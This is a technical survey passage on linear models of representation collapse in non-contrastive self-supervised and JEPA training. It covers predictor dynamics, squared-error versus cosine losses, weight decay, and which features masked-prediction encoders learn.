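In the linear model of Tian and colleagues, a mode collapses if its predictor eigenvalue starts below a threshold, and strong enough weight decay collapses every mode. Other small models behave differently. The threshold disappears if the predictor adapts instantly. With a loss that ignores embedding length, weights can shrink without the representation collapsing. Even without weight decay or augmentation noise, a few contradictory samples can cause a collapse that begins only after the network has fitted most of its data.

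### A predictor that is always optimal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn reward. Many agents also learn to predict the embedding of the next state of their environment from that of the current one, so consecutive states play the role of a positive pair. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this training for an environment with finitely many states. The encoder is a matrix $\Phi$ with one row per state and $k$ columns, so the row for a state is its embedding. If $x$ and $y$ are one-hot vectors for the current and next state and $P$ is a linear predictor, the loss is

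$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\|P^\top\Phi^\top x-\mathrm{sg}(\Phi^\top y)\|^2.$$

Tang and colleagues assume that $P$ minimises this loss at every moment for the current $\Phi$. Write $G$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $\Phi P$, with the target held constant. By the chain rule, the gradient for the predictor is $\Phi^\top G$, which is zero because the predictor is optimal. The encoder follows $\dot\Phi=-GP^\top$. Therefore

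$$\Phi^\top\dot\Phi=-(\Phi^\top G)P^\top=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d}{dt}(\Phi^\top\Phi)=0.$$

The Gram matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ contains the squared lengths of the columns of $\Phi$ and the inner products between them. Columns that start orthogonal stay orthogonal, and the singular values of $\Phi$ never change, so the effective rank of the embeddings stays constant. This agrees with the earlier linear model, in which a faster predictor reduces the encoder's gain in strength, and an infinitely fast one reduces it to zero. Weight decay on the encoder would multiply the whole Gram matrix by $e^{-2\eta t}$, which shrinks the embeddings but does not change their effective rank.

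The result is exact only for gradient flow. A step of finite size $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon^2\dot\Phi^\top\dot\Phi$ to the Gram matrix, so the columns can drift towards each other. Tang and colleagues saw this kind of partial collapse at finite learning rates. When they trained two-column encoders on 100 random environments with small steps, the columns stayed close to orthogonal under the full recipe but began to align when stop-gradient was removed or the predictor was noisy. An optimal predictor does not guarantee good features, since using one in a deep image network gives poor accuracy.

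What the encoder learns depends on the transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. Suppose that $T$ is symmetric, all states are equally likely and the columns of $\Phi$ start orthonormal. After a rescaling of time, training follows

$$P=\Phi^\top T\Phi,\qquad \dot\Phi=(I-\Phi\Phi^\top)T\Phi P^\top.$$

Tang and colleagues proved that $f=\|\Phi^\top T\Phi\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of the predictor, never decreases. It is largest when the columns of $\Phi$ span the $k$ eigenvectors of $T$ with the largest absolute eigenvalues.

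One of these eigenvectors is the constant vector, which carries no information about the state. Its eigenvalue is 1, the largest possible, because every row of $T$ sums to 1. For $k=1$, the maximum of $f$ gives every state the same embedding, which is complete collapse. For $k\ge2$, the conserved Gram matrix rules out complete collapse, since identical embeddings would make the columns parallel, but one dimension can still represent the constant feature.

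Training need not reach the maximum. Tang and colleagues give the example

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.9\\0.9&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad k=1.$$

The eigenvectors are $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue $1$, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue $-0.8$. Both are local maxima of $f$, with values 1 and 0.64. From a random starting direction, training ends at the constant vector $(1,1)$ about 54% of the time. Otherwise it ends at $(1,-1)$, where $f$ is lower but the two states are distinguished. Training that starts near $(1,-1)$ cannot end at a point that is not an eigenvector, although Tang and colleagues say it does. $f$ is zero at all such endpoints, and by their own theorem it cannot fall from 0.64 to zero.

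If $T$ is not symmetric, $f$ can decrease. Tang and colleagues therefore added a second encoder and a backward prediction of the current state from the next one. Under weaker assumptions, this pair of encoders moves towards the top singular vectors of $T$. In a deep agent trained on 30 tasks, the two-way version performed about as well overall as the one-way version.

In practice, these predictors usually also receive the agent's action. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis by giving each action $a$ its own optimal predictor and transition matrix $T_a$. The Gram matrix is still conserved. If actions are chosen uniformly and the matrices $T_a$ are symmetric with shared eigenvectors, the objective ranks each eigenvector by the mean of its squared eigenvalue across actions:

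$$\mathbb E_a[\lambda_a^2]=(\mathbb E_a[\lambda_a])^2+\mathrm{Var}_a(\lambda_a).$$

A predictor that ignores actions ranks features by the first term alone. In an example with two states and two actions, "stay" keeps the current state with probability 0.9 and "switch" changes it with probability 0.9. The vector $(1,-1)$ has eigenvalue $0.8$ under "stay" and $-0.8$ under "switch". These average to zero, so a predictor that does not receive the action gains nothing from this feature, even though it is the only one that identifies the state. The feature's action-conditional score is 0.64.

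Khetarpal and colleagues tested both versions as auxiliary losses. Agents with action-conditional prediction did better on three of four grid-world tasks and two of three classic control tasks, and equally well on the rest. An objective with only the variance term did badly. It drops the constant vector, which has eigenvalue 1 under every action and which a linear fit of total future reward needs as its intercept.

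### Squared error and cosine loss, mode by mode

BYOL and SimSiam use a cosine loss, while most of the theory uses squared error. Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, compared the two for a linear encoder with DirectPred, which computes the predictor from the correlation matrix of the embeddings instead of training it. Each predictor eigenvalue $p_m$ is then a positive power of the variance of the embeddings along mode $m$. Let $z_m$ be an embedding's coordinate along that mode, averaged over augmentations. For squared error,

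$$\dot z_m=p_m(1-p_m)\,z_m.$$

Each mode evolves separately and grows or shrinks until $p_m=1$. For the cosine loss, when the eigenvalues are of similar size,

$$\dot z_m\approx\kappa_m\,p_m\Big[\sum_{k\ne m}p_k(p_k-p_m)\Big]z_m,\qquad\kappa_m>0.$$

The cosine loss couples the modes, because normalising an embedding divides every coordinate by the same length. For example, eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 all grow towards 1 under squared error. Under the cosine loss, their bracketed terms are $-0.13$, $0.02$ and $0.17$, so the largest mode shrinks and the smallest grows fastest. Growth stops when all three are equal.

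The final value common to all the modes depends on the starting weights. Multiplying the encoder by a constant does not change a cosine loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the encoder's weights and gradient flow keeps their overall norm constant. With isotropic inputs, the constant norm fixes the total variance of the embeddings, which is split equally among the modes at the end of training.

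Halvagal and colleagues then worked out what happens without stop-gradient or without the predictor.

| Loss | Full method | No stop-gradient | No predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Every $p_m$ tends to 1 | Every mode decays, at rate $(1-p_m)^2$ | No change |
| Cosine | The $p_m$ become equal | The $p_m$ diverge | The $p_m$ become equal, slowly |

They simulated a linear network with 15 inputs and 10 outputs and found the predicted behaviour in all six cases, but two entries need qualification.

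The first is "no change" for squared error without a predictor, whereas the encoder in the earlier linear model decays to zero at rate $\sigma^2+\eta$ in this case. The results differ because Halvagal and colleagues average the error over augmentations without the input. Their equation for one view is $\dot z^{(1)}=z^{(2)}-z^{(1)}$, and the two views have the same average, so the average change is zero. But the gradient for a weight is the error multiplied by the input. Both contain the same augmentation noise, so their product does not average to zero, which produces the $\sigma^2$ in the decay rate.

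"No change" therefore holds in the limit of weak augmentation and no weight decay. The simulation was close to this limit, with $\sigma^2=0.01$. This makes the decay 25 times slower than the fastest growth with a predictor, which occurs where $p_m(1-p_m)$ reaches its maximum of $1/4$. In the same limit, the final predictor eigenvalue is 1 instead of $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, and without weight decay there is no threshold below which modes die.

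The second is the divergence under a cosine loss without stop-gradient. This loss is also unchanged when the encoder is multiplied by a constant, so in exact gradient flow the total variance stays fixed and the eigenvalues cannot all grow. Finite steps can produce growth because a step perpendicular to the weights always lengthens them, which may explain the growth in the simulation.

When Chen and He removed stop-gradient from SimSiam, they saw neither shrinking nor divergence, but a network that gave every input the same non-zero output. A linear encoder without a bias cannot do this. The prediction for a cosine loss without a predictor has the same weakness. SimSiam also computes its loss with the views swapped, so without a predictor, its stop-gradient only halves the gradient. Training then simply minimises the cosine loss, and a constant output is a minimum.

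### Removing the penalty on small modes

In both equations the leading factor $p_m$ slows the growth of small modes. Halvagal and colleagues designed a loss, IsoLoss, that removes it. For squared error it is

$$\mathcal L_{\rm iso}=\tfrac12\|z^{(1)}-\mathrm{sg}(z^{(2)}+z^{(1)}-W_pz^{(1)})\|^2.$$

The two copies of $z^{(1)}$ cancel in value, so the loss keeps its original value. Only the copy outside the stop-gradient contributes to the gradient, and the error no longer passes back through the predictor. The modes follow $\dot z_m=(1-p_m)z_m$.

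With weight decay added to these equations, a mode's growth rate under the original loss is $p_m(1-p_m)-\eta$, which is negative for small $p_m$, so a weak mode decays to zero. Under IsoLoss the rate is $1-p_m-\eta$, so a weak mode grows whenever $\eta<1$ and settles at $p_m=1-\eta$. Halvagal and colleagues observed the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained with the cosine versions of the losses. More weight decay left fewer eigenvalues active under DirectPred, while under IsoLoss all of them became active but ended up smaller.

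IsoLoss also made the EMA target less important. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, DirectPred reached 92.0% accuracy with an EMA target and 12.1%, close to chance, without one. IsoLoss reached 91.5% in both cases. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, removing the EMA target lowered IsoLoss's accuracy from 69.0% to 64.3%, so IsoLoss did not replace everything the EMA contributes. BYOL, with its nonlinear predictor, was slightly more accurate than IsoLoss on both datasets.

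With DirectPred's predictor, the eigenvalues in the ResNet-18 broadly followed the equations. They settled near 1 under squared error and slowly approached one another under the cosine loss. With BYOL's trained nonlinear predictor, the eigenvalues spread over a wide range under squared error, contrary to the equations. Under the cosine loss, they followed the predicted behaviour closely and grew in steps, one after another.

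### Weight decay with normalised embeddings

Bao (2025), in *Feature Normalization Prevents Collapse of Non-contrastive Learning Dynamics*, kept weight decay and augmentation noise, trained the linear predictor by gradient flow, and used the cosine loss. The difficulty is that the loss divides by the length of each embedding, which varies from input to input. For Gaussian inputs in very high dimension these lengths concentrate around a single value, so Bao could replace them with matrix norms. Let $a=\|W\|_F$ and $b=\|W_pW\|_F$, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between $W$ and $W_pW$, each treated as one long vector. For a balanced mode,

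$$\dot p=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\left[\frac{p^2}{ab}-\frac{c\,p^3}{b^2}-\frac{2p^6}{ab^3}\right]-\eta p.$$

The corresponding equation for squared error was cubic in $p$, and this one has degree six. But the sixth-degree term is small when many modes are active. With $h$ equal modes, it is $2/h$ times the cubic term, or 0.4% of it for $h=512$. The norms in the denominators matter more, because they strengthen the growth term $p^2/(ab)$ as the weights shrink.

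With $\sigma^2=0.1$, $c=1$ and strong weight decay ($\eta=0.5$), zero is the only stable value when $a=b=1$. When $a=b=0.5$, a second stable value appears at about 0.42, and modes that start above about 0.17 move towards it. Under squared error, $\eta=0.5$ exceeds the limit $1/(4(1+\sigma^2))\approx0.23$, so every mode decays to zero however small the weights become.

The norms also fall fast enough that a weak mode can start below the threshold and end up above it. For a mode well below the average, the threshold is roughly $\eta(1+\sigma^2)ab$. If weight decay halves every weight in the encoder and the predictor, $a$ halves and $b$ falls to a quarter because it involves both matrices. The threshold therefore falls to an eighth, while the mode only halves.

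Bao observed this in a simulated linear SimSiam with 64-dimensional embeddings. The norms shrank gradually, and around epoch 2,200 the leading eigenvalue moved from a regime where only zero was stable to one with a non-zero stable value. Bao also trained SimSiam with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy stayed above chance at weight decays much larger than the usual $10^{-4}$.

The stable value holds only for the norms at a given moment, as Bao acknowledges, and in gradient flow the norms keep falling. The gradient of the cosine loss is perpendicular to the encoder's weights, so weight decay alone controls their length, and $\|W(t)\|_F=e^{-\eta t}\|W(0)\|_F$. The predictor shrinks in the same way, so all the eigenvalues tend to zero. Normalisation protects their relative size, which is all that a cosine loss depends on. In real training, finite steps lengthen the weights, which works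 against the decay.

Experimental results for squared error are mixed. Bao reports that BYOL and SimSiam collapse immediately with it, but Halvagal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on squared error without collapse, using predictors computed from the embeddings.

### Samples that cannot be matched consistently

In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) removed the network and applied gradient flow directly to the embeddings. Their model has $n$ classes with $N$ samples each. Every sample and every class label has an embedding, and a squared-error loss pulls each sample's embedding and its label's embedding together. The setting is closer to classification than to SimSiam, but it becomes ordinary two-view training if each label stands for an original image and its samples are altered copies of that image.

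If each sample belongs to exactly one class, the classes stay apart and do not collapse. The samples and label of each class converge to a weighted average of their starting positions, and the loss reaches zero. Yao and colleagues then tied a fraction $r$ of the samples to all the labels at once. They call this frustration and use it to model label noise, poor data or a network too limited to separate some inputs. A frustrated sample sits in the middle of all the labels and pulls each of them towards it.

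For one class, let $\delta v$ be the distance of its label from the average label along some direction, and let $\delta u$ be the same quantity for the mean of its consistent samples. With learning rate $\gamma$,

$$\dot{\delta u}=-\gamma(\delta u-\delta v),\qquad \dot{\delta v}=-\gamma N\,[\delta v-(1-r)\,\delta u].$$

When $N$ is large, the label adjusts almost at once to $\delta v=(1-r)\,\delta u$. Substituting this into the first equation gives $\dot{\delta u}=-\gamma r\,\delta u$. Samples of the same class thus come together at rate $\gamma$, but the classes merge at the much slower rate $\gamma r$.

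With $r=0.05$, the spread within a class falls below 1% of its starting value by time $5/\gamma$, while the classes keep 78% of their separation. By time $60/\gamma$, only 5% of the separation is left. If we analyzed only early training, we would see well-separated classes and miss the collapse.

Yao and colleagues also saw two stages in real networks, a LeNet trained on MNIST and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, both without weight decay. Training accuracy rose quickly and then declined, while the smallest distance between two label embeddings kept shrinking. The minimal model explains the shrinking distance but not the falling accuracy. In the model, all separations shrink by the same factor and the spread within each class shrinks faster, so the label nearest to a consistent sample remains the right one. The loss of accuracy must come from something the model omits, such as the noise of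 training on small batches or unequal merging of classes.

With a linear head $H$ shared by samples and labels, the loss compares $Hu$ with $v$ and $Hv$ with $u$. Adding this head changes the outcome only if training also uses stop-gradient. Without stop-gradient, shrinking all the embeddings together lowers any non-zero loss, so the loss must be zero at any stationary point. That requires $Hq=v_i$ for each frustrated sample $q$ and every label $v_i$, so all the labels must coincide.

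With stop-gradient and an invertible head, an equilibrium need not have zero loss. It satisfies

$$Hu_i=v_i,\qquad Hq=\bar v,\qquad Hv_i=(1-r)u_i+rq,$$

where $u_i$ is the common embedding of the consistent samples in class $i$ and $\bar v$ is the average label. Applying $H$ to the last equation and subtracting the average over classes gives

$$H^2(v_i-\bar v)=(1-r)(v_i-\bar v).$$

The labels can stay apart along directions in which $H^2$ has eigenvalue $1-r$. Here the conflicting targets cause the shrinkage, and the head applies it, as the predictor does in the linear model. Labels that coincide also satisfy the equations, so stop-gradient allows separation but does not guarantee it.

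In simulations with stop-gradient, the eigenvalues of $H^2$ gathered near $1$ and $1-r$, and some were near zero. In one run that Yao and colleagues plotted in two dimensions, the labels merged along one direction but stayed apart along the other, which is dimensional collapse. On MNIST, stop-gradient kept training accuracy high and the labels separate, but this was a single run of only 200 epochs.

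A final test replaced the free embeddings with a linear encoder trained on two classes of 64-dimensional inputs, some of them deliberately mislabelled. Without a head or stop-gradient, the label embeddings approached each other even when no sample was mislabelled, because a linear map cannot place every sample exactly on its label and shrinking all the embeddings reduces the remaining error. Mislabelled samples made the label embeddings approach each other faster late in training. With the head and stop-gradient, the label embeddings stayed apart and accuracy came close to $1-r$, the best possible when a fraction $r$ of the labels is wrong.

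## Linear models of joint-embedding prediction from masked inputs

In a JEPA, the two views have different roles because the target contains content that the masked context lacks. Linear models of this training address when an encoder's very small weights grow instead of collapsing, and which features the encoder learns if they grow.

### When the encoder leaves zero

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, studied a linear JEPA with an encoder $W$, a predictor $W_p$ and an EMA target $W_a$. The context $x_1$ is the input $x$ with random entries set to zero. A random diagonal mask $M_2$ also hides some coordinates of the target embedding. The loss is

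$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\|W_pWx_1-\mathrm{sg}(M_2W_ax)\|^2.$$

With $\Sigma_{11}=\mathbb E[x_1x_1^\top]$, $\Sigma_{X1}=\mathbb E[xx_1^\top]$ and $\bar M_2$ for the average mask, gradient flow gives

$$\dot W=-W_p^\top W_pW\Sigma_{11}+W_p^\top\bar M_2W_a\Sigma_{X1},\qquad \dot W_a=\beta(W-W_a).$$

Zero weights are an equilibrium, and the question is whether small weights grow away from it. Suppose first that the predictor is fixed. The equations are then already linear in $W$ and $W_a$, so linearising around zero involves no approximation. If the matrices also share eigenvectors, the system splits into modes. For one mode, with encoder weight $w$ and target weight $w_a$,

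$$\dot w=-\sigma w+\gamma w_a,\qquad \dot w_a=\beta(w-w_a).$$

The drive $\gamma$ pulls the encoder towards the target. The decay $\sigma$, which in this model is a rate and not a noise level, comes from the part of the loss that penalises large predictions. To find the growth rates, let both weights change as $e^{\lambda t}$. The second equation gives $w_a=\beta w/(\lambda+\beta)$, and substituting this into the first gives $(\lambda+\sigma)(\lambda+\beta)=\beta\gamma$. With $\mu=\gamma/\sigma$, this becomes

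$$\lambda^2+(\beta+\sigma)\lambda+\beta\sigma(1-\mu)=0.$$

The constant term is the product of the two roots. If $\mu>1$, it is negative, so one root is positive and the mode grows. If $\mu<1$, both roots are negative and the mode decays. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, the mode grows at a rate of about 0.084 when $\mu=2$ and eventually decays at a rate of about 0.048 when $\mu=0.5$.

The EMA speed $\beta$ multiplies the constant term without changing its sign, so it affects how quickly a mode grows or dies but not which of the two happens. At $\mu=2$, a mode takes about 11 time units to grow a hundredfold with $\beta=1$, 55 with $\beta=0.1$ and 470 with $\beta=0.01$. This fits experience with I-JEPA, where an EMA target does not reliably prevent complete collapse.

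In the analysis of *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining*, the EMA matters more than in the linear model, because the encoder escapes collapse only if its updates outpace the EMA's smoothing. In experiments on images and sensor data, the collapsed phase lasted thousands of steps. A slow target also prolongs the early phase in the linear model, so a short training run could end before a growing mode became visible. But no choice of $\beta$ makes a mode with $\mu<1$ grow.

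### What masking and the predictor contribute

The ratio is a product of a data factor and a predictor factor:

$$\mu_{k\ell}=\frac{c_k}{a_k}\cdot\frac{q_\ell}{p_\ell}.$$

Here $a_k$ and $c_k$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_{11}$ and $\Sigma_{X1}$ for data mode $k$, and $p_\ell$ and $q_\ell$ are those of $W_p^\top W_p$ and $W_p^\top\bar M_2$ for predictor mode $\ell$.

The data factor is a regression coefficient, the best multiplier for predicting the full input from the masked one along that mode. It has a simple form when every input coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and survives masking with probability $r$. A covariance between an original coordinate and a masked one is multiplied by $r$. A covariance between two different masked coordinates is multiplied by $r^2$, because both must survive. If $s_k$ is an eigenvalue of the original covariance matrix, then

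$$c_k=rs_k,\qquad a_k=r^2s_k+r(1-r),\qquad \frac{c_k}{a_k}=\frac{s_k}{1-r+rs_k}.$$

Two coordinates with correlation 0.8 have eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. At $r=0.5$ their data factors are 1.29 and 0.33.

De Melo Costa and colleagues argue that heavier masking lowers $\mu$ because it weakens the correlation between the views. The formula supports this only for modes with $s_k<1$. For $s_k>1$, hiding more entries raises the data factor, because the variance of the context falls faster than its covariance with the target. Their measurements are also mixed. In linear models with small initial predictors, the median initial $\mu$ rose from 1.76 when the context kept many entries to 2.71 at a medium level, then fell to 2.46 when it kept few.

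Multiplying $W_p$ by $\alpha$ multiplies the drive by $\alpha$ and the decay by $\alpha^2$, so the predictor factor $\mu$ is proportional to $1/\alpha$. A smaller initial predictor therefore makes escape easier. Weight decay $\eta$ limits this effect, because the encoder then grows only if $\gamma>\sigma+\eta$, and a very small predictor can make the drive too small to satisfy this condition. For the model of Tian and colleagues, the condition gives the same threshold as before, 0.12 in the worked example.

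### How many dimensions can emerge

Near zero, $W$ is a sum of rank-one pieces, each pairing one data mode with one predictor mode. Only pieces with $\mu_{k\ell}>1$ grow. De Melo Costa and colleagues proved that the rank of the growing part cannot exceed the number of distinct data modes or the number of distinct predictor modes among these pieces.

In the example with two correlated coordinates, the predictor factor is $1/\alpha$ when $W_p=\alpha I$ and the target is unmasked. At $\alpha=2$, the two ratios are 0.64 and 0.17, and the encoder collapses completely. At $\alpha=1$, they are 1.29 and 0.33, so only one dimension emerges. At $\alpha=0.25$, they are 5.14 and 1.33, and both dimensions can emerge. These counts are upper limits on the number of dimensions that emerge, because modes grow at different rates and the fastest can dominate the embeddings.

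This calculation relies on an assumption that De Melo Costa and colleagues call approximate spectral decoupling: the two data matrices share eigenvectors, and so do the two predictor matrices. The condition on the data matrices holds exactly in the example because all coordinates have the same variance. With unequal variances, masking makes the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_{11}$ differ from those of $\Sigma_{X1}$. For the predictor, a generic $W_p$ is not symmetric, so the drive can have complex eigenvalues, and $\beta$ can then affect whether a mode escapes. De Melo Costa and colleagues derived cruder conditions for collapse and for escape that don't need the assumption.

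In practice, the predictor trains together with the encoder. The encoder appears twice in the predictor's gradient, in the prediction error and as the predictor's input, so the gradient is of order $\delta^2$ when the encoder and target weights have size $\delta$. De Melo Costa and colleagues proved that the predictor moves by at most order $\delta^2$ while the encoder grows to size $\delta$. The number of growing modes stays the same during this phase, provided no ratio is too close to 1. This holds for any predictor learning rate if the initial weights are small enough. The result does not cover weight decay on the predictor, which changes $W_p$ even when the encoder is zero.

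### The test on tabular data

De Melo Costa and colleagues trained more than 800 configurations of a JEPA with a linear encoder on three tabular datasets (aloi, helena and jannis). They varied the predictor's initial scale and the share of the input left in the context. The accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the embeddings dropped sharply near the predicted boundary $\mu=1$.

The predicted limit on the rank, computed from singular values at initialisation, also tracked the effective rank of the embeddings. Over 810 runs, the correlation was 0.91 on helena and aloi and 0.62 on jannis. De Melo Costa and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation on jannis to nearly equal leading eigenvalues, which let a small violation of the decoupling assumption mix the modes. These results support the predicted limit as a predictor of rank, but the correlations would also be high if the true threshold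 were somewhat above or below 1.

Averages over groups of runs reveal some exceptions. The last row of the table is for T-JEPA, a transformer version trained on jannis.

| Model | Context kept | Initial predictor | Median initial $\mu$ | Effective rank, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear encoder | High | Small | 1.76 | 16.2 to 16.3 |
| Linear encoder | High | Large | 0.53 | 8.2 to 5.9 |
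| Linear encoder | Low | Small | 2.46 | 11.1 to 4.6 |
| T-JEPA | Low | Small | 0.21 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The first two rows match the theory. In the third, rank fell even though the median ratio was well above 1. The criterion applies only to the start of training and does not guarantee that rank will stay high later. In the fourth, rank more than doubled although at least three quarters of the measured ratios averaged 0.55 or less. A few modes with ratios above 1 could have started the growth, but the bound was derived for a linear encoder and does not apply to a transformer. De Melo Costa and colleagues also used the analysis to design ResidualPred, a transformer predictor that starts close to the identity.

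### Which features a deep linear JEPA learns

Masked autoencoders (MAEs) also receive incomplete inputs, but they reconstruct the missing content, such as pixels, instead of predicting an embedding. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) compares the two objectives using a linear encoder made of $L$ matrices, followed by a single matrix that serves as the predictor in the JEPA or the decoder in the MAE. The JEPA uses stop-gradient but no EMA.

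Let $x$ be the context and $y$ the target. Each coordinate is a separate feature, with variance $a$ in the context, covariance $c$ between context and target, and regression coefficient $\rho=c/a$, the same ratio as the data factor above. A feature with a large covariance can still have a low $\rho$ if its context is noisy.

Littwin and colleagues start all $L+1$ matrices at the same small scale and align them with the features. Along each feature, every matrix then keeps a common strength $u$, and the encoder's total strength is $u^L$. The reconstruction target is $y$, while the JEPA target is $u^Ly$. Up to the unit of time, their equations become

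$$\text{reconstruction:}\quad \dot u=u^L\,(c-au^{L+1}),$$

$$\text{JEPA:}\quad \dot u=u^L\,(cu^L-au^{L+1})=u^{2L}(c-au).$$

In both equations, the term with $c$ drives growth and the term with $a$ slows it. Under reconstruction, the ratio of the slowing term to the driving term is $u^{L+1}/\rho$, which is negligible while $u$ is small. In the JEPA, the ratio is $u/\rho$ because the target also starts out small. With $L=3$ and $u=0.2$, the ratios are $0.0016/\rho$ and $0.2/\rho$. Noise in the context therefore slows the JEPA from the start but hardly affects early reconstruction.

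The table gives an example with two features, where $L=3$ and every matrix starts at $u=0.2$, so the encoder's strength starts at 0.008. Feature A has the larger covariance but is noisy, and feature B has the larger regression coefficient.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance $c$ | 1 | 0.8 |
| Context variance $a$ | 2 | 0.8 |
| Regression coefficient $\rho$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reconstruction: time to half of final encoder strength | 11.9 | 15.1 |
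| JEPA: time to half of final encoder strength | 1,213 | 1,049 |
| Reconstruction: final encoder strength | 0.59 | 1 |
| JEPA: final encoder strength | 0.125 | 1 |

Reconstruction learns A first, while the JEPA learns B first. The JEPA's order depends on the starting scale. If every matrix starts at 0.1 instead, the JEPA learns A first, at about 26,900 compared with 28,600 for B, because growth is slowest at the beginning, where $u/\rho$ is smallest and the covariance matters most. For two features with equal covariance, the JEPA learns the one with the larger $\rho$ first at any small starting scale.

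Setting $\dot u=0$ gives a final encoder strength of $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ under reconstruction and $\rho^L$ in the JEPA. Adding layers therefore greatly strengthens the JEPA's suppression of features with $\rho<1$. With ten layers, feature A would end at about 0.001 in the JEPA. The feature would still be present, but a model trained on the embeddings for a later task could easily fail to use it, and the embeddings would have a low effective rank.

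This model fits the earlier stability condition. At the start, the JEPA's drive is proportional to $cu$ and its decay to $au^2$, so their ratio is $\mu=\rho/u$. Features with $\rho$ above the initial $u$ grow. As the predictor strengthens, $\mu$ falls until it reaches 1, where growth stops.

Littwin and colleagues checked the ordering without the special starting weights by training five-layer linear encoders of width 100 from ordinary random initialisation on Gaussian data. When covariance and regression coefficient ranked the features in opposite orders, the reconstruction model learned the features in order of covariance, while the JEPA learned them in order of regression coefficient. All the data in these tests had independent features, and Littwin and colleagues expect real data to differ considerably.

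### Noise with and without stop-gradient

A theorem from November 2026 seems to point the other way. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, studied encoders that predict the embedding of the next observation, and concluded that with stop-gradient, directions of pure noise go unpenalised. Let $z$ be the embedding of the current observation and $z'$ the target embedding of the next. For a linear encoder with the best linear predictor, the remaining loss is

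$$\mathcal L^*=\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_{z'}-\mathrm{tr}\big(C^\top\Sigma_z^{-1}C\big),$$

where $\Sigma_z$ and $\Sigma_{z'}$ are the covariances of the two embeddings and $C$ is the covariance between them. The first term is the variance of the target and the second is the part of it that the predictor explains.

Without stop-gradient, both terms depend on the encoder. A coordinate that contains only unpredictable noise adds its variance to the first term and nothing to the second, so shrinking it lowers the loss. With stop-gradient, the first term is constant during an update, so the noise coordinate has no effect on the loss and the update does not shrink it.

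This applies to noise that has its own coordinate. Noise mixed into a coordinate that also carries signal increases $\Sigma_z$ and reduces the explained variance, so the loss penalises it even with stop-gradient.

The more important difference between the two papers is how they treat the predictor. Ren and colleagues set it to its least-squares optimum, which is zero for pure noise. A zero predictor passes no gradient back, so the encoder's noise weights stay where they are. In the model of Littwin and colleagues, the predictor starts at a small positive value and learns along with the encoder. For pure noise, $c=0$ and $\dot u=-au^{2L+1}$, so the noise weights shrink. Littwin and colleagues also describe the speed of learning, while Ren and colleagues describe the final objective, but this explains only part of the difference because the final strength $\rho^L$ also favours features with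 little noise.

They shrink very slowly, though. With $a=1$, $L=3$ and a starting value of $u=0.2$, the encoder's noise strength falls only from 0.0080 to 0.0068 by time 1,049, when feature B reaches half its final strength. Noise is weak in this model mainly because it starts weak and does not grow.

The final strength $\rho^L$ also depends on the starting weights. Training stops for a feature once the predictor's strength equals $\rho$, whatever the encoder's strength. The encoder ends at $\rho^L$ because all the matrices start equal and remain equal. If the encoder started much stronger than the predictor, a noisy feature could remain strong at the end. The results are therefore compatible, since the stop-gradient loss doesn't itself penalise a separate noise direction, but joint training from small, balanced weights leaves such directions weak.

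The two analyses agree even when features compete for the same embedding coordinate. Ren and colleagues calculated that, with stop-gradient, a new feature replaces the current feature if the new one is more persistent, meaning that more of its value carries over to the next step. For a stationary feature, persistence is the regression coefficient of its next value on its current value.

Limited data makes unpenalised noise more harmful. In a finite sample, unrelated noise values appear slightly correlated from one step to the next. For $T$ observations of dimension $d$ with noise level $\sigma$, these chance correlations have order $\sigma^2\sqrt{d/T}$ when $d$ is much smaller than $T$. With stop-gradient, an encoder may learn them instead of a weak signal, which Ren and colleagues call signal collapse. The embeddings can still be well spread out and have a high effective rank, so they show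 neither complete nor dimensional collapse. Detecting the failure requires testing on held-out data whether the embeddings predict the true state.

Ren and colleagues tested this with a point moving around a circle, observed in 32 dimensions with added noise. The version with stop-gradient recovered the point worst on short trajectories, as the theory predicts, and at high speeds, which the theory does not explain. A version that replaced stop-gradient with a penalty to keep the embeddings from shrinking along random directions did much better.

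However, training without stop-gradient can discard useful content, because the loss penalizes anything hard to predict, just as it penalizes noise. In another linear experiment, the four-dimensional state consisted of a controllable arm and an object that moved only when the arm touched it, while the embedding had three dimensions. Without stop-gradient, the encoder dropped the object in about half of 20 runs. With stop-gradient, it kept the object but represented the arm's position less accurately.

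### Features selected as sets

Littwin and colleagues assume that each feature predicts only its own future. A traffic light that changes at random would then be useless to a JEPA, since its next colour is unpredictable. But its current colour helps predict whether a cyclist will stop. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that a JEPA therefore selects features as a set. If $Y_t(S)$ denotes the values at time $t$ of the features in a set $S$, the ideal encoder represents the set that maximises

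$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

among all sets that exactly fill the embedding's capacity. Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the current values reduces uncertainty about the next ones.

The proof assumes that a regulariser fixes the distribution of the embeddings and that prediction errors are Gaussian, with the same variance in every direction. A smaller squared error then always means more mutual information. The result describes the best possible encoder but does not establish whether training reaches it.

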